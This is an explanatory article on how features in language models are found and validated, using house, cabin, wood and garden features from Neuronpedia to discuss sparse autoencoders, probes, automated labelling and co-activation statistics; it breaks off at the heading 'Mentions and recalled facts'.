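# Concept features in language models and how they are validated: the example of a house

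## What is a feature in a language model?

A feature in a language model is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to be present when the text has a particular property, such as being in Arabic script or being about a house. Looking for these directions and working out what they represent is a large part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks. Researchers have published features for many things, including the Golden Gate Bridge, DNA sequences and brain science.

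A house is a good running example because everyone knows what one is and awkward cases (a tent, a houseboat, the White House) are easy to think of. No published study appears to have applied all the tests that researchers now use to a single feature for dwellings, so most of the evidence comes from features for other things.

### From text to a list of numbers

A language model takes text and computes a score for every possible next token. Tokens are mostly short words and fragments of longer ones; "The house has a red" is about five tokens. The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, which is the same wherever that token occurs, and then passes the lists through a stack of layers.

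Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds to the lists instead of replacing them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the output of the layer below. The attention module, Attn, adds information from other tokens, and $h'_\ell$ is the running total after that addition. The multilayer perceptron, MLP, then transforms each token's list of numbers separately. The word "house" starts as the same list in "in the casino, the house" and "at the end of the lane, the house", but the lists become different because attention mixes in information from the preceding words. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector, and in a large model it is thousands of numbers long.

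After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and another function turns the scores into probabilities. After "The house has a red", the tokens "roof" and "door" should get high scores and "theorem" a low one. Whatever the model has computed about the text by a given layer is in the activation vectors at that layer. Any representation of "this is about a house" at that layer must therefore be in those vectors, but this doesn't tell us what form it takes.

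### Why a neuron is a poor unit

In the simplest arrangement, each concept would have its own number, and the number for houses would go up for houses and stay at zero otherwise. The natural place to look for such numbers is inside the MLP, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. Researchers call these numbers neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to neurons in an image model that detect curves, but they add that neurons that correspond this clearly to one concept seem to be rare in large language models.

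Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. One neuron in it responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. Hard-to-interpret neurons like this one were common in the model. One of the team scored a sample of neurons and features for how interpretable they were, without knowing which was which, and the median neuron scored zero, meaning the scorer could not form any hypothesis about what it represented.

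A single concept can also be spread over many neurons. Bricken and colleagues found a direction that is active on Arabic script. 27 neurons have weights of magnitude at least 0.1 in it, and the three largest of these weights are negative. The neuron whose activity follows this direction most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of that mixture. Someone who examined the 512 neurons one at a time would probably conclude that the model had no representation of Arabic. A representation of houses could be missed in the same way.

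### Directions instead of neurons

A direction is a list of numbers as long as the activation vector itself: so much of this neuron, so much (possibly a negative amount) of that one. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, break it into two claims. When several concepts are present, their vectors add up; when a concept is present more strongly, its vector gets longer. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), calls these properties composition as addition and intensity as scaling, and treats them as separate from the question of whether a concept needs more than one dimension. In symbols,

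$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where each $d_i$ is a direction and each $f_i$ is a number giving its strength on this token. A text about a house with a garden should then produce an activation vector with a house part, a garden part, and whatever else is going on in the sentence.

The idea that concepts are directions goes back to word vectors, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". Such analogies are less reliable than their fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on the early analogy tests but under 30% on a larger one. The strong form of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, is false, because some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak form, that some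 concepts are directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that it is almost unfalsifiable, because any counterexample can be dismissed as an exception. They want every claim tied to one model, one place in that model, one concept and one collection of texts. By that standard, "language models have a house feature" is too vague to test, and a testable version would be "at layer 20 of this model, on these ten thousand paragraphs, this direction tracks dwellings".

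### Superposition

A vector of $d$ numbers allows only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, and people surely write about far more things than these few thousand directions could represent. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks get around this limit through superposition, which uses directions that are only almost at right angles. The number of such directions that fit grows exponentially with $d$, so a network could store far more features than it has neurons. Each neuron would then take part in many unrelated features and would look polysemantic when studied alone.

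There is a price. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write out what happens when one tries to read feature $i$ from the vector $h$ along some readout direction $v_i$:

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot d_i)\, f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot d_j)\, f_j$$

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The term before the plus sign is the signal. The sum after it is cross-talk, a little of every other feature that is present and whose direction is not quite perpendicular to the readout. Cross-talk is tolerable only if few features are present at once. Language mostly meets this condition, since hardly any sentence is about houses, tax law, Korean grammar and DNA together.

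The smallest case stores two features in a single number. Suppose the number is +1 when the text is about gardens, −1 when it is about tax law and 0 when it is about neither. A decoder that interprets positive values as gardens and negative values as tax law is wrong only when the text is about both, because the two values then cancel to 0. Shi and colleagues show that if each subject occurs independently with probability $p$, this decoder recovers a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of the variation in each feature, which is about 99% when $p$ is 0.01. A linear decoder, which can only multiply the number by a constant and add another constant, never recovers more than half of the variation, however rare the features are.

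Elhage and colleagues saw such arrangements emerge when they trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present together, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, they stored all five, as a pentagon. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are present at once, a layer whose width grows like $k^2 \log m$ is enough to store them all and read each one back linearly. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

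None of this shows that real language models are in superposition, and neither do polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles make neurons look polysemantic if the features are rotated 45 degrees away from the neurons. Bricken and colleagues describe another way polysemantic neurons can arise, using a model with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own next token. Reserving the neuron for one context gives a prediction loss of about 0.8, while sharing it between two gives about 0.7, so training favours sharing even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis. The question matters less than it might seem for finding a house feature, because whether features are crowded or only rotated, the practical advice is to search among directions rather than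 neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

The difficulty is that a researcher has only the activation vectors. Nobody knows the directions, how many there are, or their strengths on any token. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few features from a large stock, its dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set it out in three equations. The encoder computes a strength for each feature from the activation vector $x$:

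$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Each feature has its own list of weights $w_i$, which the encoder multiplies with $x$, and its own constant $b_i$, which acts as a threshold. ReLU turns any negative result into zero. A feature is active on a token when this number is above zero, and researchers also say that it fires. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions:

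$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The constant $b$ is a fixed starting point common to all tokens. Training adjusts the weights, constants and directions so as to make the following loss small on average:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The squared distance between the original and the rebuilt vector is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which grows in proportion to each feature's strength and has a weight, $\lambda$, that the researcher sets. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of features on every token, and the result would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. The penalty includes the length $\|d_i\|$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to match, which would leave the rebuilt vector unchanged. Penalizing the number of active features would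 be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that count is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient can't guide training.

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron model and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the originals.

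### A small example with invented numbers

Suppose a model's activation vectors have only three numbers each, and an SAE trained on them has learned four features. Suppose also that the encoder weights equal the feature directions and all the constants are zero. On the last token of "they sat in the garden behind the house", the activation vector is (3.2, 2.4, 1).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder result | After ReLU |
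|---|---|---|---|
| house | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| garden | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| wood | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| tax law | (0, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 |

For the house feature, the encoder computes 0.8 × 3.2 + 0.6 × 2.4 + 0 × 1 = 4. The decoder reconstructs the vector as 4 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1) = (3.2, 2.4, 1). This expresses three numbers that had no particular meaning as 4 parts house and 1 part garden. Four features fit into three dimensions because garden and tax law point in opposite directions along the same axis. The garden part gives tax law a value of −1, which ReLU sets to 0.

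The reconstruction error is zero, and with $\lambda$ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × (4 + 1) = 0.5. A dictionary made of the three neurons would also rebuild the vector exactly, but its strengths of 3.2, 2.4 and 1 would give a penalty of 0.66. The penalty therefore pushes training towards house and garden rather than the neurons.

On this token alone, however, the penalty does not favour separate directions for house and garden. A single direction for "house with garden", pointing straight at (3.2, 2.4, 1), would need a strength of only about 4.12 and incur a penalty of 0.41. The case for separate directions comes from the rest of the text, where a house or a garden can appear without the other. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until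 the day there is a tree and no sidewalk, which then takes two words, "nosidewalk" and "sidewalktree". Separate words for tree and sidewalk are more efficient if one appears without the other often enough. The paper supports this argument with SAEs trained on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features turned up again in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. What an SAE learns about houses or gardens therefore depends considerably on how often they appear separately in the training text.

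The penalty also tends to make a trained SAE understate how strongly a feature is present. In the example, lowering the strengths from 4 and 1 to 3.95 and 0.95 reduces the loss slightly, from 0.5 to 0.495. Newer designs avoid this. A Top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths on each token and sets the others to zero, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate cut-off for each feature. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers now use the version with the simple penalty mainly as a baseline.

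### What reconstruction leaves open

An SAE is trained only to reconstruct activation vectors, and its loss does not include the model's next-token scores. A direction can therefore be in the dictionary because it accounts for some of the variation in the vectors, whether or not any later layer uses it. Bricken and colleagues concede that their features could in theory reflect structure in the training data and have no bearing on how the network functions. They also see an advantage in this, because the SAE was not trained on the features' effects on the output, so those effects can serve as an independent check.

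The part of an activation vector that an SAE fails to reconstruct may also matter. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activation vectors inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A concept missing from the SAE's features may still be present in the part it fails to reconstruct.

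Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. The two most modest claims are that the vector contains the information and that a given kind of reader can recover it accurately. The third is that someone has identified the direction itself. The last three concern the model's workings: that the rebuilt vectors can replace the originals without changing its behaviour, that intervening on the feature changes behaviour as the account predicts, and that the account predicts cases it was not fitted to. A low training loss is evidence for the two modest claims, but it does not establish which directions are the right ones and is very little evidence about the model's use of them.

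### Linear probes

If the concept is known in advance, a researcher can look for its direction more directly by training a linear probe. The researcher collects texts, labels each one as being about a house or not, and trains a classifier that multiplies the activation vector $h$ by a single list of weights $p$ and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Under Garg and colleagues' strict definition, the probe recovers the concept on a set of texts when $p \cdot h$ is within a small tolerance of the concept's true value $z$ for every text in the set. An SAE needs no labels, so it can find concepts nobody thought to label, but it takes more work because someone then has to figure out what its directions stand for.

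A linear probe can do poorly because it tests for a different concept from the one the model represents. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. A researcher whose probe for "house" does poorly might likewise find that the model instead distinguishes indoors from outdoors, or homes from other buildings.

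The weights of a good probe need not point in the same direction as the feature it detects. Garg and colleagues describe overlapping directions for cats and happiness. The best probe for cats points slightly away from the cat direction to be exactly perpendicular to the happiness direction. SAEs have separate encoder weights and decoder directions for the same reason.

A probe can miss information that is present, as in the example of two features sharing one number. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe reads. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature repeatedly conflates whether a representation forms with whether later computation uses it. Only intervening on the model can show whether it uses the representation.

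### Four things that go by one name

Researchers define "feature" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it can mean a direction in the model or an element of an SAE's dictionary, and some researchers call the dictionary element a "latent" to distinguish the two. Garg and colleagues use "feature" for a property of the text that exists independently of any model. Barez and colleagues reserve it for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, so finding a direction with an SAE is not enough to call it a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and did not settle on one.

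In the house example, it helps to distinguish the concept, the model's activity, the feature and the label. The concept is a dwelling, and whether a paragraph is about one is a fact about the paragraph. The model's activity is the few thousand numbers that a particular model computes at one layer for one token. In most SAE research, the feature is a direction that some method extracted from that activity, with a number for its strength on each token. Another dictionary trained on the same model may not contain it. The label is the word "houses", which a person or another language model wrote after looking at texts where the feature was strongly active. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) treats such labels as brief anchors for interpretation, not definitive names.

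Any of the links between them can fail while the others hold. A model may contain information about houses that the SAE missed. Or the SAE may have found a real and useful direction that is active on text by estate agents but not on a poem about a cottage. In that case the label "houses" is wrong, though the direction itself may be fine.

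## What do published features for houses, cabins, wood and gardens look like?

Neuronpedia is a public website for looking up features that researchers have found in language models. Its search covers more than 50 million features and other directions, many of them for buildings and the things around them. For example, feature 13820 in one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has the label "references to specific types of small, rustic residential structures", and the list of tokens on its page begins with "cabin".

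### What is on a feature page

Most people read a feature's label first. According to Neuronpedia's site guide, *SAE Features*, visitors can vote on labels and add their own, and some labels have a score out of 100.

The top-activating examples are short passages around the tokens where the feature was strongest. They are better evidence than the label, which only summarizes them. On Neuronpedia, the examples for one feature include *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and *A Brief History of Time*, with the strongest activity on "Kill", "Years" and "Brief", so the feature clearly has something to do with the titles of famous works. Saved copies of most of the pages described below show the notice "No Known Activations" instead of examples. The features must have been active on some text, because their densities are above zero, but these copies provide only the label and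 the numbers as evidence. On the live site, visitors can also type their own sentences and see how active the feature is on them.

Activation density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active. For the Gemma cabin feature, Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.004%, measured on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. That is about 3.1 million tokens, so the feature was active on roughly 126 of them. The number of independent examples may be even smaller, because a story set in a cabin will use the word repeatedly.

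The page also lists the tokens with the highest and lowest logit weights. A logit weight is how much the feature, when active, directly raises or lowers the score of a given next token. It comes from multiplying the feature's direction $d$ by the row $u_t$ that belongs to token $t$ in the model's final matrix:

$$w_t = u_t \cdot d$$

A feature with strength $f$ and weight $w_t$ for a token adds $f \times w_t$ to that token's score. In GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, a house feature has a weight of 1.43 for "wives" and 1.09 for "keeping". Because the function that turns scores into probabilities is exponential, this feature multiplies the odds of "wives" over "keeping" by $e^{0.34f}$, which is about 1.4 at strength 1 and about 30 at strength 10. This calculation ignores a rescaling step just before the final matrix and whatever later layers do with the feature.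 Weights from different models can't be compared directly, because a feature with small weights can have a large effect if its strengths run into the hundreds.

### Two features labelled "cabin"

The table gives some of the highest logit weights for six features. A hyphen marks a token that continues a word instead of starting a new one.

| Feature | Model and layer | Density | Some of the tokens it raises most |
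|---|---|---|---|
| cabin | Gemma 2 2B, layer 0 | 0.004% | cabin 3.66, cabins 2.72, chalet 1.02, cottage 0.99 |
| cabin | GPT-2 small, layer 7 | 0.100% | -geon 0.79, Mock 0.65, -witch 0.64, Designs 0.64 |
| house | GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 0.022% | -wives 1.43, -wife 1.31, -keeping 1.09, -holders 0.97 |
| wood | GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.059% | -working 1.10, pulp 1.09, -worker 0.98, -yard 0.95 |
| garden | GPT-2 small, layer 9 | 0.041% | garden 1.00, gardens 0.98, hose 0.85, vegetables 0.80 |
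| dwellings | Gemma 2 2B, layer 25 | 0.277% | homes 1.40, houses 1.19, dwellings 1.02, apartments 0.93 |

Neuronpedia gives the GPT-2 cabin feature two labels that both mention "cabin", but the tokens the feature raises have nothing to do with cabins. Its largest negative weight (−0.89) is larger in magnitude than its largest positive one, whereas the Gemma feature's largest positive weight is nearly six times the size of its largest negative one. A token list like the GPT-2 feature's is probably close to noise.

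The density is also suspicious because the feature is active on one token in a thousand, far more often than "cabin" occurs in ordinary English. It is probably active on plenty of text that doesn't mention a cabin. Someone who labels the feature from its strongest examples would miss this if the other activations are weak.

The label could still be right, because layer 7 is in the middle of the model and a feature there can also affect the output through later layers, which logit weights leave out. *Query Lens*, a method presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, adds these indirect effects and also looks at which input tokens activate a feature. It produced coherent lists of tokens for some features whose ordinary logit weights made no sense. The GPT-2 cabin feature might be one of these, or its label might be wrong.

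The Gemma list is weaker evidence than it appears. The feature comes from the first layer, where an activation vector is still mostly the token's embedding, the list of numbers that the model assigns to that token. Gemma 2 and GPT-2 each use a single table of embeddings, both to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score next tokens at the end. A direction that picks out the token "cabin" will therefore give a high score to "cabin", which hardly ever follows itself in text, and to any token with a similar embedding, whether or not the model uses that direction to predict anything.

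The SAE behind one garden feature in GPT-2 reads the vectors before any layer has run, when the model has not yet combined any word with any other. The feature's highest weights on Neuronpedia are for "garden" (3.71) and "gardens" (3.06), and the list also includes "lawn", "backyard" and "kitchen". The list shows that these words have similar entries in the embedding table, but we can learn little from it about what the model does with a text about gardens.

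### Houses, housewives and houseboats

According to Neuronpedia, GPT-2's house feature raises the probability of several tokens that complete words beginning with "house": "wives" (housewives), "wife" (housewife), "keeping" (housekeeping), "holders" (householders), "hold" (household), "warming" (housewarming) and "plant" (houseplant). Two others, "acles" and "cle", are harder to explain. The feature is presumably active on the token "house" and helps the model predict how a longer word will end. One of its labels, "references to the concept of 'House' in various contexts", doesn't describe this function.

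The same pattern appears in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta. Neuronpedia lists a house feature at layer 28 of this model that raises the tokens "boat", "wives", "wares", "keeping", "guest" and "mates". All of these can follow the letters "house" to form a word, but only one of those words, "houseboat", names a dwelling.

Neuronpedia lists the ten tokens whose logits the dwellings feature at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B raises most. All ten are plural nouns, including "residences", "kitchens" and the French "maisons". Layer 25 is the model's last, so no later layer can change the feature's effect, and the logit weights show nearly all of what it does to the next token. It makes the model more likely to write a plural word for a kind of building. Its label mentions "cozy homes", which suggests that it may be active on words like "cozy", just before the noun.

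A model can have both kinds of feature for one concept. According to Neuronpedia, one garden feature in Llama 3.1 8B raises the scores of "ers", "ias", "shed", "hose" and "gate", which fit after the word "garden" (gardeners, gardenias, garden shed). Another at the same layer raises the scores of "garden" itself, "plants", "planting" and the French "jardin", and Neuronpedia gives it a density of 0.186%, about nine times that of the first. Someone who searched the site for Llama's garden feature could find either one, and their idea of how the model handles gardens could depend on which they found.

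On Neuronpedia, the top tokens for GPT-2's wood feature include some related to the material, such as "pulp" and "grain", and others that complete words beginning with "wood", such as "wind" (woodwind) and "ruff" (woodruff, a plant). The top tokens for GPT-2's garden feature are more closely related to gardens. Neuronpedia's top ten include "hose", "vegetables" and "flower", but also "hire".

A porch feature comes closest to a feature for parts of a house. It raises the logits for "porch", "patio", "doorstep", "courtyard" and "lawn", and one of its labels on Neuronpedia describes features of a house such as driveways. It also raises the logit for "storefront", which fits better with its other label, about residential or commercial properties. Its density is 0.015%, so it would be active on fewer than 500 tokens in a sample of 3.1 million.

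### When labels disagree

Many feature pages on Neuronpedia have two labels, each written by a different language model. A feature at layer 2 of GPT-2 has one label about the word "house" as part of something larger, and another about houses or buildings of various kinds. If the feature is active on "House of Representatives", only the label about the word is right. Another GPT-2 feature has one label about different parts of a house and another that reads "repeated mentions of 'house.'" The labels in each pair predict activity on different texts, so at least one of them must be inaccurate.

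A feature's label can also conflict with its logit weights. One Gemma 2 feature is labeled "Houses and buildings", yet nine of the ten tokens it lowers most on Neuronpedia are forms of "home" and "house". Perhaps the feature is active just after such a word and makes the model less likely to repeat it. The label would then describe the input fairly but be misleading about the output. Neuronpedia labels a feature in the larger Gemma 2 27B "lodging and rental units", while its token list includes "cottage", "chalet", "cabin", "villa" and "bungalow". A feature for holiday rentals would explain both the label and the tokens, but only the activating examples could confirm this.

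Agreement between the label and the list isn't always a good sign either. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, a method in current use, gives the labelling model the ten tokens that the feature raises most, along with 24 tokens of text around each peak, so the labels tend to match the list. One such label, for a feature in the newer Gemma 3, is "cottage, cabin, or small dwelling", and the feature's top tokens on Neuronpedia are "Cottage", "cottage" and "cottages", followed by "smuggling".

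Automated labelling sometimes fails visibly. In one case on Neuronpedia, the label field contained the labelling model's entire reasoning instead of the short description the instructions called for. The model listed the peak tokens as "Lookout, alan, something, locked, locked, locked, locked, time, time, DIAG" and considered several explanations without settling on one. There may be no short description that fits the feature.

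### How a language model writes and scores a label

Nobody can read the examples for millions of features, so researchers have automated the job. The method goes back to 2023 and OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how it works:

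1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record how active the neuron is on each token. Keep the passages where it is most active.
2. Show some of these passages, with the activity on each token, to a stronger model (GPT-4), and ask it for a short description.
3. Give the description to GPT-4 again, with passages it has not seen, and ask it to predict the activity on each token.
4. Compare the predictions with the neuron's real activity.

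The score is usually the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Suppose, with invented figures, that a house feature has strengths of 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 3 on the six tokens of "the old house by the lake". A model given only the label "houses" predicts 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation is high, about 0.93, even though the label doesn't explain the activity on "lake". Doubling every prediction would not change the correlation.

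Most of the descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. The low scores may be due more to the neurons than to the method, since many neurons respond to a mixture of things. OpenAI also searched for directions that were easy to describe, by adjusting a direction to fit its description and then describing it again. In one layer, directions found this way scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons.

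A high score could still be misleading. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated each GPT-4 description as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about the concept and no others. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates. OpenAI warned that its descriptions only capture a correlation between the neuron's activity and the input text, and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

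Current methods ask an easier question. In 2024, the nonprofit group EleutherAI released a set of tools that mark the active tokens in a passage instead of listing numbers. It put the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features at 1,300 dollars with an open model, compared with about 200,000 dollars for earlier methods. To score a label, a model reads it alongside a passage with some tokens marked, and answers whether the marked tokens fit the label. This test is called fuzzing. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* gives the formula:

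$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

$P$ is the number of passages where the feature is active, and $TP$ is the number of those that the scoring model classifies correctly. $N$ and $TN$ are the same counts for passages where the feature is inactive. If the model accepted 90 of 100 active passages and rejected 80 of 100 inactive ones, the score would be 0.85. A model that answered "yes" every time would score 0.5. The active passages come from ten levels of activity, from weak to strong, so a label that fits only the strongest examples should score lower.

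### How far to trust the scores

The inactive passages are usually random and rarely mention buildings, so the label "buildings" could score well for a feature that is active only on houses. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder passages, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For a house feature, these might be about hotels or barns. In the study, two models from different companies write labels, and each tests only the other's.

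*C²R* (2026) uses these scores in a typical way, to compare dictionaries. For each of 128 features per SAE, one model wrote a label from 15 passages and another predicted whether the feature would be active on 15 new ones. The predicting model matched human annotators 97.3% of the time, which is good evidence that it can stand in for a human in this task. However, a person who relies on the same vague label can make the same mistakes.

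A high score may not even depend on the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 features. The software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in active passages and 3.6 in inactive ones. A rule that ignored the label and the text, and only compared the number of marks with the number used for inactive passages, scored 0.969. The language models that read the labels scored 0.838. A version of the rule that was not given that number scored 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

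Chen retested one of the language models without the clue and its score stayed about the same, so these results don't show that the models relied on the clue. They also don't overturn published rankings of features. In another test, on passages without such clues, the scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the feature's real activity when the model was given the right label, and 0.013 when it was given another feature's label. Labels therefore carry information, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 is a poor measure of how much. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) likewise found that most of the variation in scores comes from how the labelling and scoring are run.

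Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, object to having language models both write feature labels and judge them with no correct answers to check against. Their tool compares labels from three models and three kinds of score, and asks a person to look at selected cases. It distinguishes bad labels, which miss a pattern in spelling or context, from bad features, which have no coherent pattern to describe. If GPT-2's layer 2 house feature tracks the word "house" inside longer names, its label about buildings misses a spelling pattern and a better label would fix the problem, but relabeling would not fix a cabin feature that is active on unrelated text.

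### Animals and their labels

A small exploratory project tried a more direct check on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, using the same layer 25 dictionary that contains the dwellings feature. The researchers gave the model 111 sentences such as "The dog is a mammal" and collected the labels of the five most active features on each animal's name, for a total of 555 labels. They then searched each label for a mention of the animal, its class or animals in general.

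They classed 461 of the 555 labels, or 83%, as unrelated to the word. Most of the rest referred only to animals in general, and nine matched the particular animal. The strongest feature's label was related to the word no more often than the weaker features' labels were. Of the 111 top labels, 13 were related, compared with 31 of those in second place.

The paper describes its matching as crude because it looked for set words. It would have rejected "equine" for a horse, and it did reject a label about seafood dishes that might have fitted a fish. The paper treats such cases as a minor source of error. The choice of layer is probably a bigger problem. By the last layer, the model is about to predict the word after "dog", so its strongest features may relate more to the next word, "is", than to dogs, and an accurate label would count as unrelated. The result is a good reason not to treat the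 labels of the most active features as a summary of a text's subject, but it doesn't show how many of the 461 labels were wrong.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, avoid the guesswork by starting from texts that people have already labelled. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on most posts with a given tag and on few without it. When they turned these features up, the model wrote about the tagged subject far more reliably than earlier work with Neuronpedia's labels had suggested. Part of the improvement came from a filter that kept only features likely to affect the output. The method works only for subjects that people have tagged, so labelling a house feature this way would require a collection in which someone had marked the posts about houses.

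## Why are features for wood and gardens active in text about a house?

Suppose a researcher runs a language model on the sentence "They bought the house in May" and finds that features labeled "wood" and "gardens" are active on the word "house". This example is invented, but similar results are common. Wood and gardens may be part of how the model represents a house, but there are at least five other possible explanations, and further observations can help tell them apart.

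| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| An earlier part of the text mentions wood or a garden | The activity stops when the researcher deletes the mention |
| The model recalls attributes of houses | Without any mention, the wood feature is active for a chalet but not for an igloo |
| The feature anticipates a word that is likely to come soon | The garden feature is active on "house" in "behind the house" but not in "the price of the house" |
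| The feature is broader than its label | It is also active on fences, driveways and other things around a home |
| Two directions overlap | The garden reading rises in proportion to the strength of the house feature |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. They are needed only if the features are active together more often than they would be by chance, so this is worth checking first.

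### How often would it happen by chance?

GPT-2's wood and garden features are convenient for this calculation because they belong to the same dictionary and Neuronpedia measured both on the same kind of sample. The wood feature has a density of 0.059% and the garden feature has one of 0.041%. If the two were independent, the share of tokens with both active would be

$$0.00059 \times 0.00041 \approx 0.00000024$$

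or about 0.24 tokens per million. The ratio of the observed share to this expected share is called lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{both active})}{P(\text{wood active}) \times P(\text{garden active})}$$

Chance alone would produce a lift of about 1. If both features were active on 24 tokens per million (an invented figure), the lift would be about 100. The maximum for this pair is about 1,700, which would mean that the wood feature was active every time the garden feature was.

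Measuring lift for features this rare takes a lot of text. If the two features were independent, a sample of 3.1 million tokens, the size Neuronpedia used, would contain an average of 0.76 tokens where both are active. The chance of finding at least one such token would be better than even, and finding exactly one would give a lift of 1.3.

Counting tokens also misses most of the ways two features can occur together. In "a wooden house with a large garden", the wood feature may be active only on "wooden" and the garden feature only on "garden". Two features could be active in exactly the same passages and still have a per-token lift of zero, so it makes sense to count passages as well. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Geometry of Concepts* with blocks of 256 tokens from 50,000 documents, and treated a feature as active only if its strength was above 1.

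Chance matches are much more common in passages than at single tokens. If the activity of the two GPT-2 features were spread evenly over the text, the wood feature would be active in about 7.3% of 128-token passages and the garden feature in 5.1%. Both would then be active by chance in about 0.37% of passages, or 91 of the 24,576 in the sample. The true shares are probably lower because real activity is clustered, as when an article about carpentry mentions wood repeatedly. A researcher therefore has to count them directly rather than calculate them from the densities.

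Two features can have a high lift only because both are more often active in text on the same topic. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1% of passages are about houses. Each feature is active in 20% of those passages and in 1% of the rest, and within each group the two are independent. Both are then active in about 0.05% of all passages, which is a lift of 3.5. If the researcher calculates lift for the house passages alone, it falls to 1.

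How the researcher chose the pair also matters. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 300 features were active on an average token, so even a short passage produces thousands of activations. Anyone who searches the list for features connected with houses will find some, so it is safer to choose the features before counting their activations.

### Mentions and recalled facts

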